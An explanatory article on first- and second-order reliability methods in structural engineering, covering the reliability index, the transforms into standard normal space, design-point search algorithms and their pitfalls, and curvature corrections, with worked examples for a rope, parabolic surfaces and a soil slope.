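# First- and second-order reliability methods: how engineers approximate small failure probabilities, and when the answers are badly wrong

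## Why small failure probabilities are hard to compute

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a structure is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. The probabilities are commonly between one in a thousand and one in a million, too small to measure by building many copies of a structure and counting the failures, so engineers have to calculate them. The classic approximations are the first-order reliability method (FORM) and the second-order reliability method (SORM), which date from the 1970s and 1980s. In both, the engineer finds the most probable combination of loads, material properties and dimensions at which the structure would fail. The engineer then approximates the boundary between safe and failed conditions near that point with a flat plane in FORM or a simple curved surface in SORM.

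### The failure integral

A rope holding up a weight is enough to introduce the vocabulary, and it is where Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, begin. The rope carries a load $S$ and can bear at most $R$, its resistance. The engineer knows neither number exactly, and so treats both as random variables. The rope breaks when the load reaches the resistance. A single function expresses this:

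$$g = R - S$$

This is the limit-state function, which is positive when the rope holds and zero or negative when it breaks. The combinations of inputs at which $g = 0$ make up the limit-state surface, the boundary between safety and failure. With two inputs, this surface is the line $R = S$ in a plane.

Failure can also mean that the rope stretches by more than some allowed length $\delta$. Then $g = \delta a E - lS$, where $a$ is the rope's cross-sectional area, $E$ the stiffness of its material and $l$ its length. Even this case has four uncertain inputs, and the surface $g = 0$ is curved. If the hook might fail before the rope does, $g$ becomes the smaller of the two resistances minus the load, and the surface has a kink.

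In general there are $n$ uncertain inputs, collected in a list $x$, and a joint probability density $f(x)$ that gives the relative likelihood of each combination. The failure probability is the total probability of all the combinations that fail:

$$p = \int_{g(x) \le 0} f(x)\, dx$$

*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) gives two reasons why this integral is hard to compute. It has as many dimensions as there are uncertain inputs, and there are usually many. The region of integration is also defined only implicitly, so to learn whether a given combination of inputs lies inside it, the engineer has to run the structural model on that combination and check the sign of $g$. For a real building, that model is typically a finite element program, which divides the structure into many small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in all of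 them.

### A case with an exact answer

For the rope, we can avoid these difficulties if $R$ and $S$ are independent and normally distributed. The margin $R - S$ is then also normal, with mean $\mu_R - \mu_S$ and variance $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each variable. The failure probability is the probability that this margin is zero or less.

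Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below $z$. Then

$$p = \Phi(-\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the reliability index. It counts how many standard deviations separate the average margin from failure.

A rope has a mean resistance of 200 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 20 kN, and carries a load with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 15 kN. The mean margin is 100 kN, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{400 + 225} = 25$ kN. Dividing the first by the second gives $\beta = 4$, so the failure probability $\Phi(-4)$ is about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 32,000.

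$\Phi$ falls very steeply in the tail. $\Phi(-3)$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, $\Phi(-4)$ about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and $\Phi(-5)$ about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so moving $\beta$ from 4 to 5 divides the probability by about 110. A small error in $\beta$ can therefore cause a large error in $p$.

The exact answer depends on the margin being a difference of normal variables. If $R$ and $S$ are both lognormal (their logarithms are normal), the same method works on $\ln R - \ln S$. For two independent inputs with other distributions, the failure probability can be computed with an integral over a single variable. But when a finite element program computes the margin from twenty inputs, there is no formula for the probability. Evaluating the margin on a grid is also impractical, because even ten inputs with twenty values each give about $10^{13}$ points.

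### The cost of counting failures

The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers draw $N$ random sets of inputs from $f$, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by $N$.

The method has a real virtue, which Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, spell out: its accuracy for a given $p$ and $N$ does not depend on the number of inputs or on the shape of the failure region, however irregular. What it does depend on is the number of failures that turn up. The estimate has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Divide by $p$ to get the relative error, which for small $p$ is close to

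$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Here $Np$ is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about $100/p$ runs, or $10^8$ runs when $p = 10^{-6}$.

For the rope this is easy, since a laptop can subtract two numbers a hundred million times in moments. Evaluating $g$ takes far longer when it is a full structural analysis. At one hour per run, $10^8$ runs take over 11,000 years of computing. This ruled the method out in the 1970s, and faster machines have not removed the problem, partly because engineers now run much more detailed models on them. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the same $100/p$ rule and note that a single run of an industrial simulation can take up to several days of processor time.

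A smaller sample usually gives an estimate of zero rather than a rough answer. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeats a simulation 30 times at each of several sample sizes, for a test case with a failure probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. At the small sizes, most of the estimates were exactly zero. All 30 repetitions produced at least one failure only at 256,000 samples, where the average was 3.7 failures. By the formula above, that still leaves a relative error of around 50%.

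A Bayesian estimate helps little when no run fails. Beck and Zuev also work through this version, which starts by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and then updates on the runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the updated mean for $p$ is 1/1,002, whether the true probability is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The mean reflects the number of runs, so an engineer learns almost nothing about the structure from it.

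Estimating the probability of rare harm from an AI model requires the same integral, with the model's prompts or its random choices of words as the inputs and a harmful output as the failed state. Sampling can again require a very large number of draws. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$.

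### An index from means and standard deviations

Long before reliability methods existed, engineers dealt with uncertainty through the factor of safety, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it must bear. They set the required ratio by judgment. Der Kiureghian, in *Structural and System Reliability*, traces the idea of deriving this ratio from probability theory to Max Mayer in 1926, and then to Alfred Freudenthal and Alfred Pugsley around the middle of the century.

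The ratio is a flawed measure because its value depends on how the engineer sets up the calculation. Ditlevsen and Madsen give the example of a reinforced concrete beam under compression and bending. The engineer has to choose an axis for calculating the bending moments, and more than one choice is natural. Moving the axis changes the resistance and the load effect by the same amount, so a safe beam stays safe, but their ratio can take any value from just above 1 to infinity.

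Cornell (1969) took the decisive step towards a probabilistic measure in *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, which proposed a framework for building codes that uses only means and standard deviations. This restriction was sensible because data on loads and strengths were scarce, and engineers could often justify a mean and a standard deviation but not a whole distribution. Cornell's index is the $\beta$ of the rope example, the mean margin divided by its standard deviation, but it doesn't assume any normal distributions.

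When $g$ is not a plain difference, its mean and standard deviation are hard to get exactly. Engineers therefore replaced $g$ with its tangent at the point where every input takes its mean value. For independent inputs this gives

$$\beta \approx \frac{g(\mu)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\partial g/\partial x_i\right)^2 \sigma_i^2}}$$

with the derivatives also taken at the means. The calculation needs one evaluation of $g$ and its slopes, against a hundred million for Monte Carlo.

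The trouble is that many different functions describe the same failure. The rope breaks when $R - S \le 0$, which is the same event as $\ln(R/S) \le 0$, or $R/S - 1 \le 0$. Here is what the formula gives for the rope above, whose failure probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ however one writes the condition:

| Limit-state function | Index $\beta$ from the formula | $\Phi(-\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R - S$ | 4.00 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
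| $\ln(R/S)$ | 3.84 | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $R/S - 1$ | 2.77 | $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| $1 - S/R$ | 5.55 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| $(R - S)^3$ | 1.33 | $9.1 \times 10^{-2}$ |

The same rope, with the same means and standard deviations, appears to have a failure probability anywhere from one in 11 to one in 70 million.

The cube example comes from Ditlevsen and Madsen, who show that cubing $g$ always cuts the index to exactly a third, no matter how small the standard deviations are, so more precise inputs would not help. In the other rows, the error comes from extrapolation. The tangent matches $g$ at the means, but the failure boundary is four standard deviations away, and each rewriting bends $g$ differently over that distance. Extrapolation causes less error when the means are close to the boundary. Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, gets 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13 for $R - S$, $\ln(R/S)$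 and $1 - S/R$ in a case only about one standard deviation from failure. So the error tends to be worst for very safe structures, which are the ones with small failure probabilities.

Ordinary choices of function can also produce large discrepancies. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (National Bureau of Standards, 1980), a study for the American standard on building loads, gives the example of a steel beam under a fixed bending moment, where only the strength of the steel and the size of the cross-section are uncertain. Comparing bending strengths gives an index of 3.97, comparing stresses gives 4.28, and using the logarithm of the ratio gives about 5.25. When the indices are converted with $\Phi$, the highest and lowest failure probabilities differ by a factor of several hundred, though a practising engineer might reasonably have picked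 any of the three functions.

Early users mostly did not convert the index $\beta$ into a probability. Ditlevsen and Madsen note that the first applications compared similar structures with the same strength formula, for instance to tune a building code, and for that purpose an index only has to rank designs consistently. The National Bureau of Standards likewise calls the probabilities computed from such an index "notional" and suitable at most for comparison. The flaw became serious once people wanted to compare different kinds of structure, or to read $\Phi(-\beta)$ as an actual probability.

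### Measuring distance to the surface

Hasofer and Lind (1974) fixed this problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* with an index that depends only on where $g$ is zero. The functions in the table are all zero in the same place, so replacing one with another does not change the index.

First, rescale each input so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the rope, let $u_R = (R - 200)/20$ and $u_S = (S - 100)/15$. The origin of these new coordinates is the average rope under the average load, and one unit in any direction is one standard deviation. The boundary $R = S$ becomes the line

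$$20u_R - 15u_S + 100 = 0$$

The index $\beta$ is then the shortest distance from the origin to that boundary, which for this line is $100/\sqrt{20^2 + 15^2} = 4$. At the nearest point, later known as the design point, resistance and load are both 136 kN. All five functions in the table share this line, so all five now give 4. The paper's abstract calls the format "fully invariant under any change of formulation of the failure criteria". In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung describes the step as switching attention from the limit-state function to the limit-state surface.

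Der Kiureghian recounts that the full version of the older method appeared in a 1974 paper by Alfredo Ang and Cornell, who acknowledged its lack of invariance in a discussion at the end. Hasofer and Lind had published the solution four months earlier.

The drawback is that $\beta$ is no longer a quick calculation at the means. Engineers must search for the nearest point on a surface they can probe only by running the model. Converting the distance to a probability is exact only when the rescaled inputs are independent and normal and the surface is flat, as it is for the rope. Ditlevsen and Madsen call the index crude because two surfaces that touch at the same nearest point get the same $\beta$, even if one bends towards the origin and the other bends away from it, which can make their failure probabilities quite different.

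## Finding the most probable failure point

Rescaling the inputs, as Hasofer and Lind did, doesn't change the shape of their distributions or remove dependence between them. A skewed load, for example, stays skewed. Engineers therefore transform the inputs into independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, before searching for the nearest failure point. These variables, written $u$, are the coordinates of standard normal space.

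### Matching percentiles

Take a single input $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that it comes out at or below $x$. The transform is

$$u = \Phi^{-1}(F(x))$$

The transformation matches percentiles, so the median of $x$ goes to $u = 0$ and the value that $x$ exceeds 2.3% of the time goes to $u = 2$. For a normal input this is the same as rescaling, but for other distributions it can be very different. The rope's load had a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 15 kN, so 160 kN is four standard deviations above the mean. If the load is normal, $u = 4$. If it follows a Gumbel distribution (a common model for the largest load in a year) with the same mean and standard deviation, then $F(160)$ is about 0.9967 and $u$ is only 2.7.

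The transform is exact, because each set of inputs keeps its probability, but it changes the shape of the limit-state surface. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives an example with two correlated inputs, one Gumbel and one Weibull, in which a boundary that is straight in the original units becomes strongly curved in standard normal space.

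In return, the probability density falls with distance from the origin in the same way in every direction. For $n$ inputs it is $(2\pi)^{-n/2} e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$, where $\|u\|$ is that distance. The design point, which is the point of the surface nearest the origin, therefore has the highest density of any failure point, and so engineers call it the most probable failure point. In the original units, though, the density on the surface is usually highest at a somewhat different point, because the transform stretches some regions more than others.

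### Inputs that depend on one another

If the inputs are dependent, transforming them one at a time gives normal variables that are still dependent. The Rosenblatt transform deals with this by conditioning each input on the ones before it:

$$u_1 = \Phi^{-1}(F_1(x_1)), \qquad u_2 = \Phi^{-1}(F_2(x_2 \mid x_1)), \qquad u_3 = \Phi^{-1}(F_3(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)), \ \ldots$$

Here $F_2(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the distribution of the second input when the first equals $x_1$. To use this, the engineer needs the complete joint distribution. Even then, the conditional distributions are often difficult to compute, as *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes.

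The Nataf transform needs much less, only the distribution of each input by itself and the correlations between them. The engineer first computes $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(x_i))$ for each input, then treats the $z_i$ as jointly normal and removes their correlation with a linear transformation. With two inputs this gives

$$u_1 = z_1, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - \rho z_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$, chosen to reproduce the known correlation between the original inputs.

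Treating the $z_i$ as jointly normal assumes a normal copula. The copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the inputs' percentiles are related. Lebrun and Dutfoy (2009), in *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?*, recount that engineers had presented the Nataf transform as a way to calculate with incomplete information and had only recently recognised it as a model of dependence. They prove that the Nataf and Rosenblatt transforms give identical coordinates if the copula is normal.

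A correlation does not determine the copula, and the choice of copula matters most in the tails. Suppose that two loads have a correlation of 0.5 after the one-variable transform, and that a structure fails when both exceed $u = 3$, which each does about once in 740 years. With a normal copula, the probability of failure in a year is about $8.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Suppose instead that in half of all years one storm causes both loads and they reach the same percentile, while in the other half the loads are independent. The correlation and each load's distribution are unchanged, but the probability of failure is $6.8 \times 10^{-4}$, about eight times as high. An engineer who knew only the distributions and the correlation could not tell these cases apart, and the Nataf transform would give the lower figure for both. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025) write that the normal copula is wrong for many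 engineering problems and leads to significant errors in reliability calculations.

If the engineer does know the copula and it isn't normal, the Rosenblatt transform is usually the right choice. *Open TURNS* (2015) describes a software package for uncertainty calculations that chooses the transform automatically: Nataf for a normal copula, generalised Nataf for other elliptical copulas, and Rosenblatt for everything else. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) warns that applying the generalised Nataf transform outside the elliptical family biases the failure probability.

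With the Rosenblatt transform, the order of the inputs can affect the result. Lebrun and Dutfoy give an example with two exponential inputs and a non-normal copula. Conditioning the second input on the first gives $\beta = 1.24$ and an estimated probability of 0.107, while the reverse order gives 1.17 and 0.122. The exact probability is 0.104. The order doesn't change the true probability, but it does change the shape of the surface in the transformed coordinates, and therefore the error from approximating that surface with a plane. With a normal copula, reordering only rotates or reflects the surface about the origin, so $\beta$ stays the same.

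### The search

The remaining task is to minimise $\|u\|$ subject to $g(u) = 0$, with $g$ now written as a function of $u$. The usual algorithm carries the names of Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler, shortened to HL-RF. From the current point $u$, it moves to

$$u_{\text{next}} = \frac{\nabla g \cdot u - g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\, \nabla g$$

where $\nabla g$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of $g$ with respect to each input, and both $g$ and $\nabla g$ take their values at the current point.

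The formula comes from treating $g$ as linear. Replacing $g$ with its tangent at the current point $u$ puts the failure surface at the points $v$ where $g + \nabla g \cdot (v - u) = 0$. These points form a plane perpendicular to $\nabla g$, so the plane's nearest point to the origin is a multiple of $\nabla g$. Setting $v = c\,\nabla g$ and solving for $c$ gives the fraction in the formula. The algorithm then repeats this at the new point. If the point stops moving, $g$ must be zero there and $u$ must be parallel to $\nabla g$, so $u$ is on the true failure surface and the line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle, both of which are also true of the nearest point.

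For the rope, where $g$ is linear, a single step from the origin reaches the design point. For other functions, the first step from the means is as long as the older index, which depends on how the engineer wrote $g$. Later steps correct this, but the way $g$ is written can still slow the search. With $(R-S)^3$, for example, the first point is 1.33 from the origin, as in the earlier table, and each further step covers a third of the remaining distance to 4.

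A curved example shows the steps more fully. Let

$$g = 5 - u_2 - 0.5(u_1 - 0.1)^2, \qquad \nabla g = \big(-(u_1 - 0.1),\ -1\big)$$

The surface is a parabola that opens downwards, with its top at $(0.1, 5)$. At the origin, $g = 4.995$ and $\nabla g = (0.1, -1)$, so the fraction is $-4.995/1.01 = -4.946$ and the first step goes to $(-0.49, 4.95)$. The search continues as follows:

| Step | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $g$ | Distance from origin |
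|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.995 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 4.95 | −0.12 | 4.97 |
| 2 | −2.25 | 3.78 | −1.54 | 4.40 |
| 3 | −2.71 | 1.15 | −0.11 | 2.95 |
| 4 | −2.74 | 0.97 | −0.0003 | 2.906 |

The iteration converges to $(-2.741, 0.965)$, with $\beta = 2.906$. The first step lands close to the surface near the top of the parabola, far from the point nearest the origin. The tangent there slopes slightly, and the next steps follow the left branch down.

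Each step needs the value of $g$ and its slopes. If the engineer gets the slopes by changing one input at a time, each step takes $n + 1$ runs of the model. Some finite element programs compute the slopes directly, which takes much less computation. Barbato and Conte (2006) say in *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses* that a FORM analysis usually takes 10 to 100 simulations, almost regardless of how small the failure probability is.

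### Cycling and shorter steps

The full HL-RF steps are not guaranteed to converge. Near a design point, convergence depends on the curvature $\kappa$ of the surface there, which is negative when the surface bends towards the origin. With two inputs, each step multiplies a small sideways error by about $-\beta\kappa$. This factor is about 0.11 at the parabola's design point, so each late step removes almost nine-tenths of the error. If the surface bends away from the origin so sharply that $\beta\kappa$ is more than 1, the error changes sign and grows.

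Take $g = 3 - u_2 + 0.25u_1^2$, whose nearest failure point is $(0, 3)$. There $\beta = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, so the factor is −1.5. From $(1, 0)$, the search goes to $(-1.10, 2.20)$, then $(1.14, 2.07)$, then $(-1.15, 2.02)$, and ends up alternating indefinitely between $(1.155, 2)$ and $(-1.155, 2)$, neither of which is on the surface. The search fails even though the problem has only one design point and a smooth boundary.

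Taking only half of each step fixes it. The search then visits $(-0.05, 1.10)$, $(0.01, 2.05)$ and $(0.00, 2.52)$ and closes in on $(0, 3)$. But half steps would slow down a search that was already converging, so it is better to shorten a step only when necessary. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, do this with a merit function, a single number that measures how good a point is:

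$$m(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 + c\,|g(u)|$$

The merit function $m$ penalises both distance from the origin and distance from the surface. The algorithm follows the Armijo rule: it tries the full step and, if $m$ does not fall enough, tries successively smaller fractions of it. Zhang and Der Kiureghian prove that a small enough step in the HL-RF direction always reduces $m$, provided that $c$ is greater than $\|u\|/\|\nabla g\|$ and the search has not already finished. In one of their examples, which has four random inputs, the original algorithm fails to converge, while the improved one finds $\beta = 1.35$ in six steps, with 17 evaluations of $g$ and 7 of its gradient.

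Other methods control the step differently. Gong and Yi (2011), in *A robust iterative algorithm for structural reliability analysis*, introduce a separate step-length parameter for strongly nonlinear surfaces. *A Novel Algorithm for Structural Reliability Analysis Based on Finite Step Length* (2019) combines that idea with the Armijo rule.

### Kinks and crashes

These remedies assume that the gradient of $g$ changes smoothly, which may not be true for a finite element model. Haukaas and Der Kiureghian (2006), in *Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis*, identify two serious obstacles: gradients that jump, and trial points so far into the failure region that the program cannot produce a result.

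Gradients can jump because of how engineers model steel. A common simplification makes stress rise along one straight line until the steel yields, then along a flatter one. The corner between the lines can put a kink in the limit-state surface. Barbato and Conte studied a steel frame with uncertain load and yield strength, which fails when the roof moves sideways by more than a set limit. For limits between 42.22 and 43.07 mm, the design point is exactly on such a kink. With a limit of 42.5 mm, even an improved HL-RF algorithm ends up cycling among three points, and two general-purpose optimisation programs have the same difficulty.

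A steel model with a rounded corner lets the search converge in seven iterations, but it also moves the surface, so the distance to the design point is 1.44 instead of the 1.29 found with the sharp corner. A tighter curve reduces the distance to 1.32 and takes 11 iterations. The engineer can reasonably accept the rounded version, since real steel doesn't have a perfectly sharp corner. Haukaas and Der Kiureghian also recommend smooth material models, and prove that the sudden unloading of yielded material, a suspected source of trouble, does not make the gradient discontinuous.

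Crashes tend to come from the first step. At the mean inputs a structure is usually elastic, so its response changes gently with the inputs, and extrapolating along the tangent puts failure far away. But the structure softens once parts of it yield, so failure is much closer. Haukaas (2004), in *Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice*, gives the example of a steel truss with 392 random inputs, which fails when its top moves more than 500 mm. The first step vastly overshoots the design point. The Armijo rule rejects three trial points before the search recovers, and the search finds the design point after a total of seven evaluations of $g$ and its gradient. This works as long as the program returns some value for the rejected points. Where the simulation may crash, Haukaas and Der Kiureghian modify the search to keep it from going so far.

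Overshooting can break the transform as well. If an input has an upper limit, $F(x)$ equals 1 there and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. *Strategies for finding the design point under bounded random variables* (Beck and Ávila da S., 2016) describes how the transform breaks down when a search pushes an input past its limits. Inputs without limits can cause a similar problem, because standard computer arithmetic rounds $\Phi(u)$ to exactly 1 once $u$ passes about 8.3.

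### Stopping at the wrong point

The search can converge to a point on the surface that is not the nearest to the origin. This is worse than crashing or cycling, which the engineer would notice. The stopping conditions require only that the point is on the surface and that the line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle, and several points can satisfy both.

Without the parabola's small offset, $g = 5 - u_2 - 0.5u_1^2$. From the origin, the first step goes straight up to $(0, 5)$ and the search stops there, giving $\beta = 5$. But the nearest failure points are at $u_2 = 1$, a distance of 3 from the origin. The first-order failure probability $\Phi(-\beta)$ is about 4,700 times larger for $\beta = 3$ than for $\beta = 5$. The point $(0, 5)$ is a local maximum of the distance along the surface, and it is unstable because any sideways error grows about fivefold at each step. This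 is how the offset of 0.1 got the earlier search moving.

A local minimum is harder to escape. The offset parabola has one on its right branch, 3.09 from the origin, and a search that starts at $(1, 0)$ converges to it. Running the model again at that point would not reveal the error, because the point is on the failure surface. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, note that engineers change the starting point or the search settings to improve their chances. Reaching the same point from several starts gives some reassurance, but it does not prove that no nearer point exists. They also point out that some models report only whether the system fails, or return nothing for certain inputs, so a gradient search has no slope to follow.

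### A soil slope with 200 inputs

Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, carry out the search on a much larger problem, a 3 m high soil slope whose cohesion (the part of the soil's strength that does not depend on pressure) and friction angle vary from place to place. They describe each pattern of soil with 200 independent standard normal variables, which need no further transform. The slope fails when its factor of safety $F$ drops below 1, and they use $g = \ln F$.

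Their main solver is a neural network trained to satisfy the equations of soil mechanics, and it does not directly provide the gradient of $F$. They therefore solve 500 random slopes and fit three surrogate models, cheap approximations of $\ln F$, to the results. HL-RF then runs on each surrogate:

| Surrogate | $\beta$ | $\Phi(-\beta)$ | $F$ from the neural solver | $F$ from finite elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
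| Linear regression | 1.23 | 0.109 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian process | 1.24 | 0.107 | 1.004 | 0.983 |
| Neural-network ensemble | 1.13 | 0.130 | 1.014 | 0.998 |

The three design points describe almost the same slope. The cosine of the angle between any two of them is at least 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. The last two columns give the results of running the full models at each design point, and all three points are within 2% of the failure boundary. All three probabilities are inside the 95% interval from Monte Carlo simulation, 0.095 to 0.134. At the design point from the linear surrogate, the cohesion falls to 72% of its mean in a weak zone just below the slope face, while the friction angle hardly changes.

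This test is fairly easy because 113 of 1,000 random slopes fail, which gives the surrogates plenty of data on both sides of the boundary. With stronger soil, only one in 1,000 fails. A linear surrogate fitted to those 1,000 slopes gives $\beta = 2.96$ and a probability of $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$. Adding 300 slopes sampled close to failure changes these to 3.21 and $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Those 300 samples, suitably weighted, give a reference value of $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$, with an interval from 6.5 to $12.0 \times 10^{-4}$. The first surrogate therefore put the boundary too close to the origin, because its data included almost no failures.

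The choice of physical model mattered more than the choice of surrogate. Bishop's method, a standard calculation that balances forces along circular slip surfaces, gives factors of safety only about 3% higher than the neural solver, but for the stronger soil it gives a failure probability 8.3 times lower.

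## Replacing the failure boundary with a plane or a curved surface

The search gives the engineer one point on the failure surface, its distance $\beta$ from the origin, and the direction the surface faces there. The failure probability depends on the whole surface, so the engineer has to assume a shape for the rest of it, which is a plane in FORM and a curved surface in SORM.

### The tangent plane

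Let $\alpha$ be the arrow of length 1 that points from the origin towards the design point, which is then at $\beta\alpha$. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, write the linear approximation of $g$ at that point as

$$g(u) \approx \|\nabla g\|\,(\beta - \alpha \cdot u)$$

This is zero or negative when $\alpha \cdot u \ge \beta$, so the approximate failure region is the half-space on the far side of a plane.

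To get its probability, rotate the axes so that the last one points along $\alpha$. Because the standard normal density is the same in every direction, the new coordinates $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ are again independent standard normal variables. The last of them is $v_n = \alpha \cdot u$. The half-space is the set where $v_n \ge \beta$ and the other coordinates take any value at all, so they contribute a factor of 1 and

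$$P(\alpha \cdot u \ge \beta) = P(v_n \ge \beta) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

This is exact for the half-space, for any number of inputs. All of FORM's error comes from replacing the true surface with the plane. For the offset parabola of the previous section, whose nearer design point has $\beta = 2.906$, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00183.

### Which inputs matter

The components of $\alpha$ are the cosines of the angles between the direction to the design point and each axis, and their squares add to 1. Engineers use them to rank the inputs by importance. At the rope's design point, resistance and load are both 136 kN, so $u_R = -3.2$ and $u_S = 2.4$. Dividing these by $\beta = 4$ gives $\alpha = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The squares, 0.64 and 0.36, are the shares of the margin's variance from the resistance (400 of 625) and the load (225 of 625).

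The unsquared values give the sensitivity of $\beta$ to each input's mean. If the mean of one input moves by a small number of standard deviations, $\beta$ falls by that number times $\alpha_i$. Raising the rope's mean load by one standard deviation, 15 kN, lowers $\beta$ from 4 to 3.4 and makes failure about eleven times as likely.

These numbers require no further model runs, but they are reliable only if the design point is correct and the plane fits the boundary well there. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* warns that they may be inadequate when there are several design points or strong curvature. For the symmetric parabola $g = 5 - u_2 - 0.5u_1^2$, a search that stops at the false design point $(0, 5)$ gives $\alpha = (0, 1)$, as if the first input had no influence. At the true nearest points, the first input has most of the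 influence, with $\alpha_1^2 = 8/9$.

With dependent inputs, $\alpha$ refers to the transformed variables. If a load comes second in a Rosenblatt transform, its value of $\alpha$ covers only the part of its variation that the first input does not explain. Papaioannou and Straub also calculate a fuller measure from the same FORM results. They split the variance of a variable that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it doesn't into what each input contributes alone and in combination with others.

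### When the error has a known sign

FORM's estimate, $\Phi(-\beta)$, is an upper bound on the failure probability if the whole failure region lies inside the half-space, because the half-space then contains every failure point and possibly some safe ones. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, point out that this holds whenever the failure region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). A convex region lies entirely on one side of any plane tangent to it.

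*New Approximations for SORM* (Zhao and Ono, 1999) gives an example of this shape. The limit-state function is $g = 80 - x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 25, and $x_2$ is lognormal with mean 80 and standard deviation 64. The design point is at $\beta = 2.552$, so FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00536. The exact probability is 0.00402, so the FORM estimate is a third too high.

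If instead the safe region is convex, it lies entirely on the origin's side of the tangent plane. Every point beyond the plane then fails, and some points in front of it may fail too, so $\Phi(-\beta)$ is a lower bound on the failure probability. This is the dangerous case, because the structure is less safe than the estimate suggests. The parabola is an example, since its safe region is the convex area under the curve.

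Many surfaces bend towards the origin in some directions and away from it in others, and then neither argument applies. However, $p$ can never exceed the probability of landing at least a distance $\beta$ from the origin, because no failure point is closer than that. With two inputs this upper bound is $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, or 0.0147 for the parabola, which is eight times the FORM value. With more inputs the bound soon becomes too loose to use.

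Convexity is a property of the whole surface, but the engineer has only looked at points along one search path. A Monte Carlo estimate comes with a standard error, whereas for a given $\beta$ FORM returns the same $\Phi(-\beta)$ whether the surface is flat or sharply bent. *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, a page in Ansys' software manual, states that the method "provides no measure of accuracy".

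The error can matter a great deal when engineers use FORM to optimise a design. In *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, Mansour and Olsson (2016) re-examined a much-studied car crash safety problem and found that all the FORM-based methods had produced designs that strongly violated the required failure probabilities.

### Adding the curvature

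SORM keeps the rotated axes and lets the surface bend. Choose the sideways axes to line up with the surface's main directions of bending. Close to the design point, the surface is then approximately

$$v_n = \beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \kappa_i v_i^2$$

where the $\kappa_i$ are the principal curvatures (negative towards the origin). For given sideways coordinates, the system fails if $v_n$ is beyond this height, which has probability $\Phi(-\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \kappa_i v_i^2)$. The failure probability is the average of this over the sideways coordinates, all of them standard normal.

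That average has no simple closed form, but the normal tail is close to exponential far from the origin. Raising the threshold from $\beta$ to $\beta + s$, with $s$ small, multiplies the tail probability by about $e^{-\beta s}$. With $s = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \kappa_i v_i^2$, the average splits into a separate integral for each direction:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-v^2/2}\, e^{-\beta\kappa_i v^2/2}\, dv = (1 + \beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$$

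Multiplying these together gives the formula of Breitung (1984), in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals*:

$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta) \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1 + \beta\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$$

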